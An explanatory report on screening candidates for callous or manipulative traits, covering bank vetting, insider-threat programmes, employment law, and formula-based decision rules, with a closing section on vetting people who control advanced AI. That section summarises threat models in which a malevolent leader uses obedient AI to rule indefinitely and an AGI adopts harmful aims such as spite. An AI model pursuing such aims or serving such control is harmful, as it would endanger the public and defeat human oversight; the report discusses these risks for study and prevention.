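Bank supervisors vet directors because a dishonest or reckless board can bring down a bank and harm its customers. The European Central Bank (ECB)'s *Guide to fit and proper assessments* lists five criteria: experience, reputation, conflicts of interest, enough time for the job, and what the new member adds to the board as a whole. Reputation covers criminal convictions and can cover open proceedings. A rejected candidate can ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review to review the decision and can also go to the EU courts.

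A UK rule makes it harder for senior bank managers to hide past misconduct. Before appointing a senior manager, a bank must ask everyone who employed the person in the past six years for a reference in a standard form. Those employers must disclose any misconduct they formally established, and they may not sign a settlement that prevents them from doing so.

Supervisors still make mistakes. In 2010 the UK regulator interviewed and approved a chairman of the Co-operative Bank, and in 2018 its successor banned him from the industry for misconduct while he was in that post. No published study seems to have tested whether these assessments keep callous or manipulative people off bank boards. The assessments examine reputation and competence, and a capable manipulator may have both.

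### Evidence that vetting prevents harm

The most direct review of reliability programmes came from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that could be misused. In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the board considered whether laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins should adopt such programmes. It reported little evidence that the measures are effective or can predict who will become an insider threat. The board had already noted in a presentation that it is hard to know what a programme has prevented (NSABB, 2008).

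Suppose that a workforce without vetting would commit one catastrophic act every ten years on average. It would still have a 14 per cent chance of going 20 years without one. If vetting halved the rate, the chance would be 37 per cent. Twenty years without such an act would therefore be only weak evidence that the vetting worked.

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) observes that people accused or convicted in several major US espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening. Passing is therefore no guarantee that someone is safe, though these cases don't show that screening is useless, because they can't include the people it turned away. Drawing on past cases, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) similarly warns organisations not to assume that background checks will solve the problem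 or that staff will recognise warning signs.

Agencies' published figures mostly describe activity. The Performance Accountability Council reports how many days investigations take, how many people are enrolled and how many alerts are new, but not how much harm the system prevents. Even less is public about the Human Reliability Program. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General did not release *Implementation and Administration of the Human Reliability Program* (2024), its audit of a site in South Carolina, because the report contains sensitive nuclear information. One public recommendation from the audit is to review possible gaps in access controls.

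Without evidence of effectiveness, it is also hard to tell which parts of a programme an employer could safely drop. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, proposed less frequent random drug testing for most plant employees and described the change as based on risk.

### Why records are harder to fake, and whom they miss

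Records are harder to fake than questionnaire answers because other people write most of them, often years before the job exists. To remove a dismissal or conviction, a candidate would have to change documents that courts and employers hold, and an invented career can contradict tax records or a former employer's files. Records therefore fail mainly when a candidate has behaved badly without being caught.

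Suppose 40 of 1,000 candidates are dangerously callous, and 25 per cent of them have serious misconduct on record, compared with 2 per cent of the other 960. A perfect search of the records finds 10 of the callous candidates and about 19 of the others. A bad record raises the chance that someone is callous from 4 per cent to about 34 per cent. A clean one lowers it only to about 3 per cent, because 30 of the 971 people with clean records are callous. If confidential settlements hid half of the callous candidates' misconduct records, the search would find only 5 of them, and a clean record would barely lower the chance that someone is callous.

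Undiscovered offenders are therefore the largest gap, and a high position can widen it. London's Metropolitan Police re-vetted an officer in 2017 and let him continue serving. In December 2022 and January 2023 he pleaded guilty to dozens of offences, including many rapes, committed over 17 years. He had come up in nine earlier reports to the police, none of which led to a conviction. The force had information about his conduct, but vetting based mainly on convictions gives little weight to a series of unproven allegations.

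Vetting can also miss people whose former employers settled complaints against them confidentially. An employer may pay a complainant to keep quiet, let the accused person resign and agree to give them a neutral reference. The next employer then sees no dismissal or finding of misconduct. An investigator can look for indirect signs, such as a sudden departure or a gap between jobs, but innocent people have those too. Former colleagues may be able to say more, unless they have also signed a confidentiality agreement.

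Records contain errors and biases. Police arrest some groups more often than others for the same behaviour, and an arrest doesn't prove guilt. The candidate should therefore see any damaging record and have a chance to answer it. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires part of this. An employer who buys a background report must give the candidate a copy before rejecting them because of it. The companies that sell these reports generally can't include arrests or lawsuits more than seven years old, but this limit doesn't apply to jobs paying $75,000 a year or more.

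### Disability law and clinical tests

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) bars employers from requiring a medical examination before making a job offer. After making an offer, an employer can make the job conditional on an examination if everyone entering that kind of job takes it. An employer that rejects someone with a disability because of the result must show that its reason is job-related and necessary for the business. Police departments therefore wait until after a conditional offer to do the full psychological evaluation.

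How the law treats a personality test depends on whether the test counts as medical. The leading decision is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Rent-A-Center, a furniture and appliance rental chain, required employees seeking promotion to take nine tests. These included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire with scales for depression, paranoia and mania. Employees with more than 12 "weighted deviations" across the tests could not be promoted. Three brothers sued on behalf of employees at 106 stores.

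Rent-A-Center argued that it had used the MMPI only to measure personality. No psychologist had interpreted the results, and the company said it had used a scoring method designed for employment. The trial court accepted this argument, but the appeals court did not. It reasoned that people with paranoid personality disorder would probably score high on the paranoia scale whichever scoring method the company used, and could lose a promotion because of it. Because the MMPI was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and could harm the job prospects of people with a mental illness, the court classed it as a medical examination.

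The court relied on guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces the law. The EEOC considers a test medical if it is designed to identify a mental disorder, but not if it measures traits such as honesty, preferences and habits. Most integrity tests therefore fall outside the restriction, and short questionnaires on dark traits probably do too. A PCL-R assessment is more likely to count as medical, because clinicians use it to assess a disorder.

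Narcissism is harder to classify. Its questionnaire was based on a clinical diagnosis, and people with narcissistic personality disorder would presumably score high on it. A rejected candidate could use the court's argument about the paranoia scale, while the employer could reply that the questionnaire was built to measure differences among healthy people. *Karraker* did not settle this point. Courts have also disagreed on tests based on the MMPI, and in 2008 the law review MTTLR described a split between the Seventh and Eighth Circuits.

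A test that men fail more often than women may also break sex discrimination law. In the earlier example of a low cut-off on sadism, 90 per cent of women but about 58 per cent of men would pass, so the men's pass rate would be about 64 per cent of the women's. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80 per cent suggests discrimination, and the employer may have to show that the test is job-related and necessary. In 2025 the president told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but rejected candidates can still sue.

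### The polygraph statute

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States from requiring or requesting a lie detector test or using its results. Federal, state and local governments are exempt, and the federal government may test some contractors' staff for national security purposes. Private firms that provide armoured cars or guards for sensitive sites may test certain applicants, as may companies that handle controlled drugs. Any employer investigating a specific theft or similar loss may ask employees to take a test, but only those it reasonably suspects. Even where the Act allows a test, a private employer can't reject or dismiss someone on the result alone.

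The Employee Polygraph Protection Act covers voice stress analysers and similar devices used to judge someone's honesty, but the Department of Labor's regulations exclude written honesty tests. Some states are stricter. Massachusetts law also covers written examinations used to detect lies. In 2024 a federal judge there refused to dismiss a job applicant's claim that an AI-scored video interview was an illegal lie detector test, but did not decide whether the claim was right.

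### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats hiring software that uses AI to filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, document how the system works and allow human oversight. Employers will have to tell candidates that they are using it, and a rejected candidate will be able to ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. Software that infers callousness from a recorded interview or a writing sample would fall under these rules.

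The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems used in hiring do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Other laws still apply, including EU data protection rules, which limit decisions that a computer makes alone and restrict the use of criminal records.

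Since February 2, 2025, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance also applies the ban to job candidates. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions or the voice, so a program that scored a candidate's face for anger or lack of remorse during an interview would probably be illegal. A program that analysed only a transcript would fall outside the ban but would still count as a high-risk hiring system. The safety exception is narrow, and an employer could not rely on it simply because a job is dangerous.

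## Combining the sources into a decision

By the end of a screening, an employer may have a questionnaire score, an interview rating, several colleagues' answers and a background report on each candidate, and must turn these into one decision. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of doing so. In clinical (or holistic) combination, people consider the evidence, sometimes as a group, and reach a conclusion. In mechanical combination, the employer applies a fixed rule, such as an equation, to every candidate's evidence. The rule can include subjective evidence, such as an interviewer's rating.

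### Formula against judgement

Simple formulas have long been used to predict how offenders behave. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors in the 1920s, such as whether a prisoner had ever held a job, and counted how many were in each man's favour. One of the 68 parolees with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. The count predicted at least as well as two prison psychiatrists, who could answer "uncertain" about difficult cases.

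The main evidence for hiring and university admissions comes from *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), which pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with what happened later. The first formula column assumes that the employer has enough data to find the best weights. The second estimates how well weights from one sample would work on new candidates.

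| Outcome | Samples | Formula, best weights | Formula, new candidates | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Advancement | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |

In many of these studies, the experts had more information than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues explain that experts give the same evidence different weights from one candidate to the next. Even a formula that copies an expert's average weights tends to predict better than the expert. Consistent weights also limit the effect of charm, because charm can raise a candidate's interview score but a bad reference keeps its full weight.

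Adding up the scores with equal weights often works almost as well as calculating the best weights, according to *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020). Equal weighting requires every score to point in the same direction, which narcissism scores did not always do in Young's experiment.

### Replies to the case for formulas

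Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average in studies of health and behaviour. By Recht's count of the 136 predictions in that analysis, formulas were clearly better in 46 per cent, about as accurate as experts in 48 per cent and clearly worse in under 6 per cent.

Recht also argues that formulas beat human judgment almost by definition once researchers judge predictions by their average success. Formulas need a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a future that resembles the past. Catastrophic abuse of power is too rare to provide such data, so a formula for dark traits has to take its weights from research on ordinary misconduct or from expert opinion.

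Another reply is that people notice things a formula leaves out. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started this debate in 1954, gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than a formula based on his past Fridays. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that human judgement can improve even a very good algorithm if people have information the algorithm lacks.

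People seem to override test results too often. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, testing increased the average time new employees stayed by about 15 per cent. Managers who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. However, length of stay is a poor guide to dark traits, since a manipulative employee may stay for years.

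For dark traits, a sensible compromise is to let assessors override the formula in one direction only. An assessor who notices something worrying that the formula missed can order an investigation of a candidate who passed, but can't clear a flagged candidate for being charming or making a good impression. No study described here tested such a rule. Assessors should also write down their reasons, as Kuncel and colleagues recommend, so that the employer can later check whether they were right.

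Employers may resist even this much restriction. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 1987 survey in which only 2 per cent of people who assess candidates individually used only formulas. Neumann, Niessen and Meijer (2025), in *Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie*, report that assessors use formulas more when they keep some say, and that the results are often still better than judgement alone. One way to give them that say is to add their overall impression to the formula as one more score. In a made-up example by Meijer and colleagues, this swapped the third and fourth of five candidates but left the first two in place.

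### The both rule and the either rule

The simplest ways to combine two sources are the "both" rule, which flags candidates only if both sources flag them, and the "either" rule, which flags them if at least one does. In the earlier case of 1,000 candidates, 40 have the trait. A questionnaire catches 67 per cent of those 40 even after they fake, and we assume that colleagues' ratings catch 60 per cent. Each source passes 90 per cent of the people without the trait.

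Suppose first that the two sources' errors are unrelated. Of the 40 people with the trait, the questionnaire flags about 27, and the colleagues also flag 60 per cent of those, or 16. The either rule misses someone with the trait only if both sources miss them, which happens to 33 per cent × 40 per cent = 13 per cent of the 40, or about 5 people.

| Rule | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
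|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire alone | 27 | 13 | 96 | 22% |
| Colleagues alone | 24 | 16 | 96 | 20% |
| Both | 16 | 24 | 10 | 63% |
| Either | 35 | 5 | 182 | 16% |

Flagging a candidate only when both sources indicate the trait suits a decision to reject someone, because few people are wrongly flagged. But it misses more people with the trait than using either source alone. Flagging a candidate when at least one source indicates the trait is better for deciding whom to investigate.

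### When the same thing misleads both sources

Now suppose that the two sources are an interviewer and a referee chosen by the candidate, with the same accuracy as before. A callous candidate with a charming manner may win over both, and an honest but abrupt candidate may put both off. Their errors are then correlated. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares of a group that each source flags, and ρ is the correlation between the two sources' verdicts within that group, then:

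c = ρ × √(s₁ × (1 − s₁) × s₂ × (1 − s₂))

share flagged by both = s₁ × s₂ + c

share flagged by either = s₁ + s₂ − s₁ × s₂ − c

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep, uses equivalent formulas to combine a blood test with a faecal test. If ρ is .50, for example, c is .115 for people with the trait and .045 for people without it.

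| Rule | Errors | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Unrelated | 16 | 24 | 10 | 63% |
| Both | Correlated at .50 | 21 | 19 | 53 | 28% |
| Either | Unrelated | 35 | 5 | 182 | 16% |
| Either | Correlated at .50 | 30 | 10 | 139 | 18% |

When the errors are correlated, the either rule misses 10 of the 40 people with the trait, compared with 5 if the errors were unrelated. The interviewer misses 13 of the 40, and the referee flags only 3 of those 13 instead of 8. The both rule catches a few more people with the trait than it would with unrelated errors, but it wrongly flags about five times as many people without it. An employer who assumes the errors are unrelated would expect a double flag to be right 63 per cent of the time, but it is right only 28 per cent of the time.

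Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that studying each test separately can't reveal the correlation between them. Researchers have to give both tests to the same people and find out who really has the condition.

### Which sources fail for different reasons

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* suggests that tests are closer to independent when they examine different aspects of a disease. The equivalent for dark traits is to choose sources that a candidate would have to mislead in different ways. No study described here measured how strongly the sources' errors correlate among real candidates, so the ratings in the table are judgements based on how each source fails.

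| Pair | What could mislead both | Gain from the second source |
|---|---|---|
| Two questionnaires, or a questionnaire and an integrity test | Skill at giving the right answers | Small |
| Interview and a referee chosen by the candidate | Charm | Small |
| Interview and software trained on observers' ratings | A confident manner | Small |
| Questionnaire and structured interview | Skill at guessing what the employer wants | Moderate |
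| Former subordinates and records | Harm that a confidential settlement covers up | Fairly large |
| Questionnaire and former subordinates chosen by the employer | A kind reputation kept up for years | Large |
| Structured interview and records | Little, unless nobody ever caught the candidate | Large |

If an employer can afford only two sources, a good choice is a structured interview and references from former subordinates whom the employer, not the candidate, selects. The interview also measures competence, and the subordinates have seen how the candidate treats people with less power. Records are a cheap third source.

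### A staged procedure

With a large intake, the order of the stages mainly affects how many conversations the employer needs. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes the usual approach to HIV testing, in which a sensitive test comes first and a more specific one confirms the positive results. If an employer gives all 1,000 candidates the questionnaire and asks eight colleagues about each person it flags, that takes about 980 conversations, compared with 8,000 for asking about everyone. But this is the both rule, so it misses 24 of the 40 candidates with the trait. On bell-curve assumptions, a lower cut-off on the questionnaire could catch 36 of the 40, along with 317 other people. The colleagues would then flag 22 people with the trait and 32 without it, after about 2,800 conversations.

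For a single powerful post, the employer can choose about ten finalists for competence and then use every source on all of them. Eighty conversations with colleagues are worth the time when so much depends on the choice. Whoever gathers each source should score it before seeing the other results, because an interviewer who has read a glowing reference will tend to agree with it. Clinical tests may have to wait until after a conditional offer, as they do in US police hiring.

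A flag should start an investigation, and it should be taken more seriously when more sources agree. For 100 such posts with 1,000 finalists in total, the numbers would be as follows if the sources' errors were unrelated.

| Result | Finalists | Have the trait | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source flags | 783 | 5 (0.7%) | Ordinary record checks |
| One source flags | 191 | 19 (10%) | More former colleagues, and questions about specific incidents |
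| Both sources flag | 26 | 16 (63%) | Full investigation, with no appointment until it ends |

Suppose the investigations identify 80 per cent of people with the trait and clear 95 per cent of the others. The employer would then reject about 28 people with the trait and 9 without it. Rejecting everyone who fails the "both" rule, without investigating, would turn away 16 people with the trait and 10 without it.

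A second assessor who has never met the candidate should then read the file and reach a separate conclusion. This person needs the original answers and documents, because the first assessor's summary would pass on that assessor's mistakes. Kuncel and colleagues think expert judgement is probably weak mainly because it is inconsistent, so averaging several raters is the most promising way to improve it. An informal chat with the board should not change the result, because Meijer and colleagues warn that impressions from unstructured interviews can dilute better evidence.

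A rejection should not be final until the candidate has had a chance to answer the specific allegations. Someone who took no part in the first decision should review the appeal. Written appeals have an advantage over hearings, which give a charming candidate another chance to win people over. The reviewer should look for new facts, such as proof that a complaint was false, rather than form a new overall impression.

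The checks should continue after the appointment, as they do in the nuclear weapons programmes. The first review could come within months, since subordinates will by then have seen how the person uses authority. But repeated checks produce more false alarms. If a yearly check wrongly flags 10 per cent of innocent people, and its errors are unrelated from year to year, about 41 per cent of innocent people will be flagged at least once in five years. If two independent sources with that error rate both have to flag someone in the same year, the figure is about 5 per cent.

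Assessors can also learn from these reviews. For rare and complex jobs, Kuncel and colleagues suggest that experts make specific predictions that others can check later. An assessor might predict that at least two of the candidate's subordinates will ask for a transfer within a year. Over many appointments, the employer would find out which assessors' warnings to trust.

### Signs that a screen is failing

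A screen that passes 90 per cent of people without the trait should flag about 100 in 1,000 candidates even if none of them has it. If it flags only 10, the candidates are probably faking, or the cut-off doesn't suit applicants. The employer shouldn't take the high pass rate as a sign that the candidates are unusually good.

Disagreement between sources is normal, but each should flag a similar number of candidates the other doesn't. In the example with unrelated errors, the questionnaire flags about 97 people the colleagues don't, and the colleagues flag about 94 the questionnaire doesn't. If those numbers were 15 and 150, many candidates would probably be fooling the questionnaire. The colleagues could also be too harsh, so the employer should investigate a random sample of the disagreements before changing either cut-off.

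Scores that bunch at the favourable end are another warning. If most applicants get the lowest possible score, no cut-off can separate them. Honest people also score low on some scales, as Walker and MacCann's students did, so the employer needs to compare applicants with similar people who have nothing at stake.

Assessors might also override the formula often, especially to clear candidates they like. The employer should count the overrides, record their direction and compare the outcomes of people hired by exception with those of other hires. If the exceptions do worse, as they did in the firms Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied, the overrides are adding errors.

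## Screening people who would control advanced AI

The procedure in the previous section works only if somebody can turn the candidate down. Many of the people who will decide how companies and governments use advanced AI face no such check, because they founded the company, own it or won an election.

### The case for screening

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) call people malevolent if they clearly show very high levels of at least some Dark Tetrad traits. They argue that such people often rise to power, with Hitler, Mao and Stalin as their main examples, and that advanced AI would let them do even more harm. In the most extreme case, a dictator with obedient AI and life-extending technology might rule forever. A callous head of an AI project might also ignore warning signs or be quick to threaten rivals. Some AI training methods rely on a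 person's feedback, so that person's character could matter a great deal too.

Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence linking leaders' traits to these wider dangers is fairly weak. They also note that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm.

They want psychologists to develop "manipulation-proof" measures, which candidates can't easily fake, and use them to screen heads of government and chief executives. Many people suspected Hitler and Stalin early on, but others could dismiss the accusation as slander, and accusers risked reprisals. A result from a test that everyone trusted would be much harder to dismiss. This argument requires a very accurate test. In the earlier base case, three out of four flags were wrong, so a flag would not settle whether an accusation was true.

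*Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) considers how malevolent people could cause harm through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. An AGI might pursue the harmful aims of whoever controls it. It might also pick up traits such as spite, which would make conflict between AI systems more likely. The person responsible could be a researcher at a leading company, a politician, a spy or an outside hacker.

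Buhler thinks ill-intentioned people deserve separate attention because they are more likely than others to seek control of AGI and to try to make their values permanent. He concedes that ordinary security measures would stop many of them, and that publicising the danger could encourage someone to try. Screening candidates would not stop someone who gained control by hacking.

Harris (2024), in *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*, proposes screening politicians, civil servants and the staff of AI companies, perhaps starting with smaller companies. Employers could screen people at hiring, before promotions or in regular reviews, and use the scores as a fixed cut-off or as one piece of evidence. Harris is most hopeful about screening at hiring, because it is easier to reject candidates than to dismiss employees.

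He also expects quick progress because few people have worked on the problem. Few have studied tests for very powerful people, but research on faking in general is more than a century old.

### The measures and how developed they are

Althaus and Baumann think existing tests partly measure the wrong traits. The PCL-R, for example, counts impulsiveness and a lack of realistic goals as well as cold traits such as cruelty and lack of guilt. In their view, someone who scores high only on the cold traits is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, because self-control helps people avoid detection. For ordinary jobs, Roth and Klehe's results suggest that the impulsive traits are the greater concern.

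The table lists measures that could be harder to fake than a questionnaire.

| Measure | Stage of development |
|---|---|
| Ratings by peers and former associates | In use, but a candidate can charm, bribe or frighten the raters |
| Background checks by investigators | Routine for security clearances, but they miss people nobody has caught |
| Staged situations that people don't recognise as tests | Some police forces use them on officers, but they are costly to keep secret |
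| Performance tests with a hidden purpose | Few exist, and their validity seems low |
| Brain scans, brain waves, pupil size and startle responses | Laboratory research on groups, with no test ready for candidates |
| Genetic scores | Too weak to judge an individual's personality |

The biological measures record reactions that are hard to control. A brain scan might show pleasure, or a lack of distress, when someone watches another person in pain. Some studies have found weaker brain responses to fearful faces in people who score high on the callous part of psychopathy. But a difference between group averages may be of little use in judging one person. If callous people's responses were half a standard deviation weaker on average, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of other people would catch only about 22 per cent of callous people.

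Researchers would also need examples of callous people to develop such a test, and Althaus and Baumann point out that diagnosed psychopaths are unlike the undiagnosed people they most want to find. Cost is less of an obstacle, because they put the price of an MRI machine at between $300,000 and $3 million, which is affordable if only candidates for a few posts are tested. Candidates might still fake the result by looking away or thinking about something else, as people can with a polygraph.

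US law is another obstacle. A scan meant to reveal a personality disorder would probably count as a medical examination, and the polygraph statute would probably forbid private employers to use scans to judge honesty.

Althaus and Baumann discuss genetic prediction mainly as a way to select embryos, not job candidates. They estimate that genes account for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in adult personality, but consider even very large genetic studies of personality fairly weak. They would favour selecting against embryos in roughly the top 1 per cent for predicted dark traits if parents ever use this kind of embryo selection. They think it is too early to campaign for this, partly because a dictatorship could use the same methods to breed out rebelliousness.

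### Who can turn them down

| Group | Who can refuse them power | Methods that reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants for sensitive jobs | The employer | Questionnaires, structured interviews, former subordinates, records and, after a conditional offer, clinical tests |
| Appointed executives and directors | The board, or the shareholders who elect it | The same methods, if the board insists |
| Founders and controlling owners | Usually nobody, once they have control | Public records, journalism and former employees' accounts |
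| Elected leaders | Voters and parties | Public records, journalism, rivals' research, and tests they agree to take |

For applicants and appointed executives, the main difference is how willing the selector is to use the methods. A board may hesitate to ask a famous candidate's former subordinates about bullying, especially if several directors already know the candidate. If a founder controls most of the votes, the directors may also owe him their seats.

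Investors have the most influence over founders before a company succeeds. They can ask for background checks, or for voting rules that let other shareholders remove the founder. A regulator could also do the screening. In the EU, anyone who wants to buy 10 per cent or more of a bank needs approval from the banking supervisor, which considers the buyer's reputation. There is no equivalent requirement for AI companies.

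Voters can't make a politician take a personality test, although they can vote against one. In the United States, the president and members of Congress have access to classified information because of their office, without the background investigation that their staff must pass. Harris suggests that parties could screen people before letting them stand for election or become ministers. Althaus and Baumann note that candidates for powerful posts have a reason to show they are trustworthy, so some might volunteer for a test. A refusal would prove little, because a politician without dark traits who faces a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm also has a reason to refuse.

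They also mention that a country could avoid the problem by choosing its leaders by lot, since those leaders would be no more likely to be malevolent than anyone else. Choosing by lot might be better than fierce competition for power if competition favours ruthless people.

### What AI companies and governments do in late 2026

AI companies now vet and monitor their staff, mainly to prevent spying. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 24 November. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. It has also recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its staff. In a filing before it went public in November, the company warned of applicants who use false identities, and of foreign states and competitors that might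 put pressure on staff after they join.

OpenAI made an FBI veteran its head of corporate security in 2025 and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

It is unclear from these accounts what the vetting covers, or whether it is stricter for staff who can copy model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Checks on identity, records and foreign ties would suit the stated aim of stopping espionage. They would also catch some callous people, but only those whose misconduct is on record.

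Insider threats drew more attention on 13 October, when federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that his lawyer called the allegations out of character and noted that the charge was illegal recording, not spying or theft of trade secrets. In the article, the head of a company that sells insider-risk software argues that employers who check someone's identity once and then trust them can miss a threat that develops later.

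*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers responded to the case by calling for tighter limits on what employees can access. OpenAI staff had raised similar concerns for years. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. One of those sources said a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights, in separate stores with strict access controls, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*.

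Mint's *AI national security threat* describes a campaign by the advocacy group Humans First for more federal scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies. Even if screening by nationality helped prevent espionage, it would not show whether someone is callous or manipulative.

The main government measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

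- internal controls on its AI models
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports

All four points of the White House AI accord concern the technology. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the controls are meant to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models", and outside auditors check whether they work. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the accord creates no common auditor and sets no single testing method. An auditor could therefore approve every control at a company without asking how its chief executive treats people.

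In September, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." (ANI, September 2026) describes the plan as concerning the pace of AI development. Evaluators who work inside a company might notice how its leaders behave, but judging that isn't their task either.

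On 4 October the president also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). None of the measures described here assesses whether the people in charge of an AI company or a government have dark traits.

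### Too few cases and too many false alarms

Few people have ever held this much power, so researchers can hardly check whether a test predicts who will abuse it. Suppose a test given to future leaders flagged four of the five who later committed serious abuses. The best estimate of its sensitivity would be 80 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 28 to 99 per cent. Narrowing this to about 10 points either way would take about 60 abusers. If 4 per cent of leaders were abusers, researchers would have to test about 1,500 leaders before they took power and follow all of them, but the world has only about 200 heads of government at a time.

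Researchers could instead test thousands of middle managers and ask their subordinates how the managers behave. This would show whether the test detects callous managers, but not whether it works on people who have been careful enough to reach the top. Althaus and Baumann expect the most dangerous people to be unusually good at hiding their traits.

False accusations are a bigger problem in politics than in hiring. If six harmless politicians stand for election and take a test that wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless people, there is a 47 per cent chance that it will flag at least one of them. An employer can investigate a flag in private before deciding, but a published flag would damage a politician at once, perhaps days before the vote.

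Althaus and Baumann accept that any real test will make mistakes. They compare it with a security clearance, an intrusive process that people tolerate because so much is at stake. They also consider the objection that it is unfair to judge people by a trait they can't change instead of by their actions. They reply that employers already select for intelligence, which people can't choose either. But a label such as "psychopath" carries a moral accusation that a low intelligence score does not, and it could follow someone for life.

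### Who would run the tests

Whoever runs such a test gains power over the people who take it. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely label their opponents as psychopaths. Soviet psychiatrists similarly diagnosed dissidents with mental illness and confined them to hospitals. A company founder could use a test to remove directors who oppose him.

Even honest assessors may favour whoever pays them, as the forensic experts in the earlier study did. The same could be true of the accord's auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells such assessments and could gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

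An independent body could choose assessors by lot and pay them from a common fund, so they would have no client to please. Everyone at the same level, including the person who ordered the assessment, would take the same one. If assessors could start an investigation but not decide its outcome, a dishonest assessor could do less damage. However, a leader powerful enough to need screening may be able to change the rules, which is a weakness of both these safeguards and the test itself.

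### Power and ordinary traits

A person may also become more callous after gaining power. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that power tends to corrupt, citing Bendahan and colleagues (2015) and Cislak and colleagues (2018), but regard malevolent traits as relatively stable over a lifetime. Both could be true if power mostly frees people to act on traits they already had. Regular checks, like those in the nuclear weapons programmes, would be useful either way, but somebody must have the authority to impose them, and founders and controlling owners can usually refuse.

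Another objection is that most harm doesn't come from malevolent people. Althaus and Baumann agree that incompetence, indifference and failures to cooperate cause many of the world's biggest problems, and that extremist ideologies have probably shaped history more than any leader's personality. Buhler adds that carelessness alone could lead to a disaster with AGI.

Althaus and Baumann reply that many people already fight dangerous ideologies, while few try to keep malevolent people out of power. They also argue that personality affects how leaders act on an ideology. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. The comparison is suggestive, but the three men ruled in very different circumstances.

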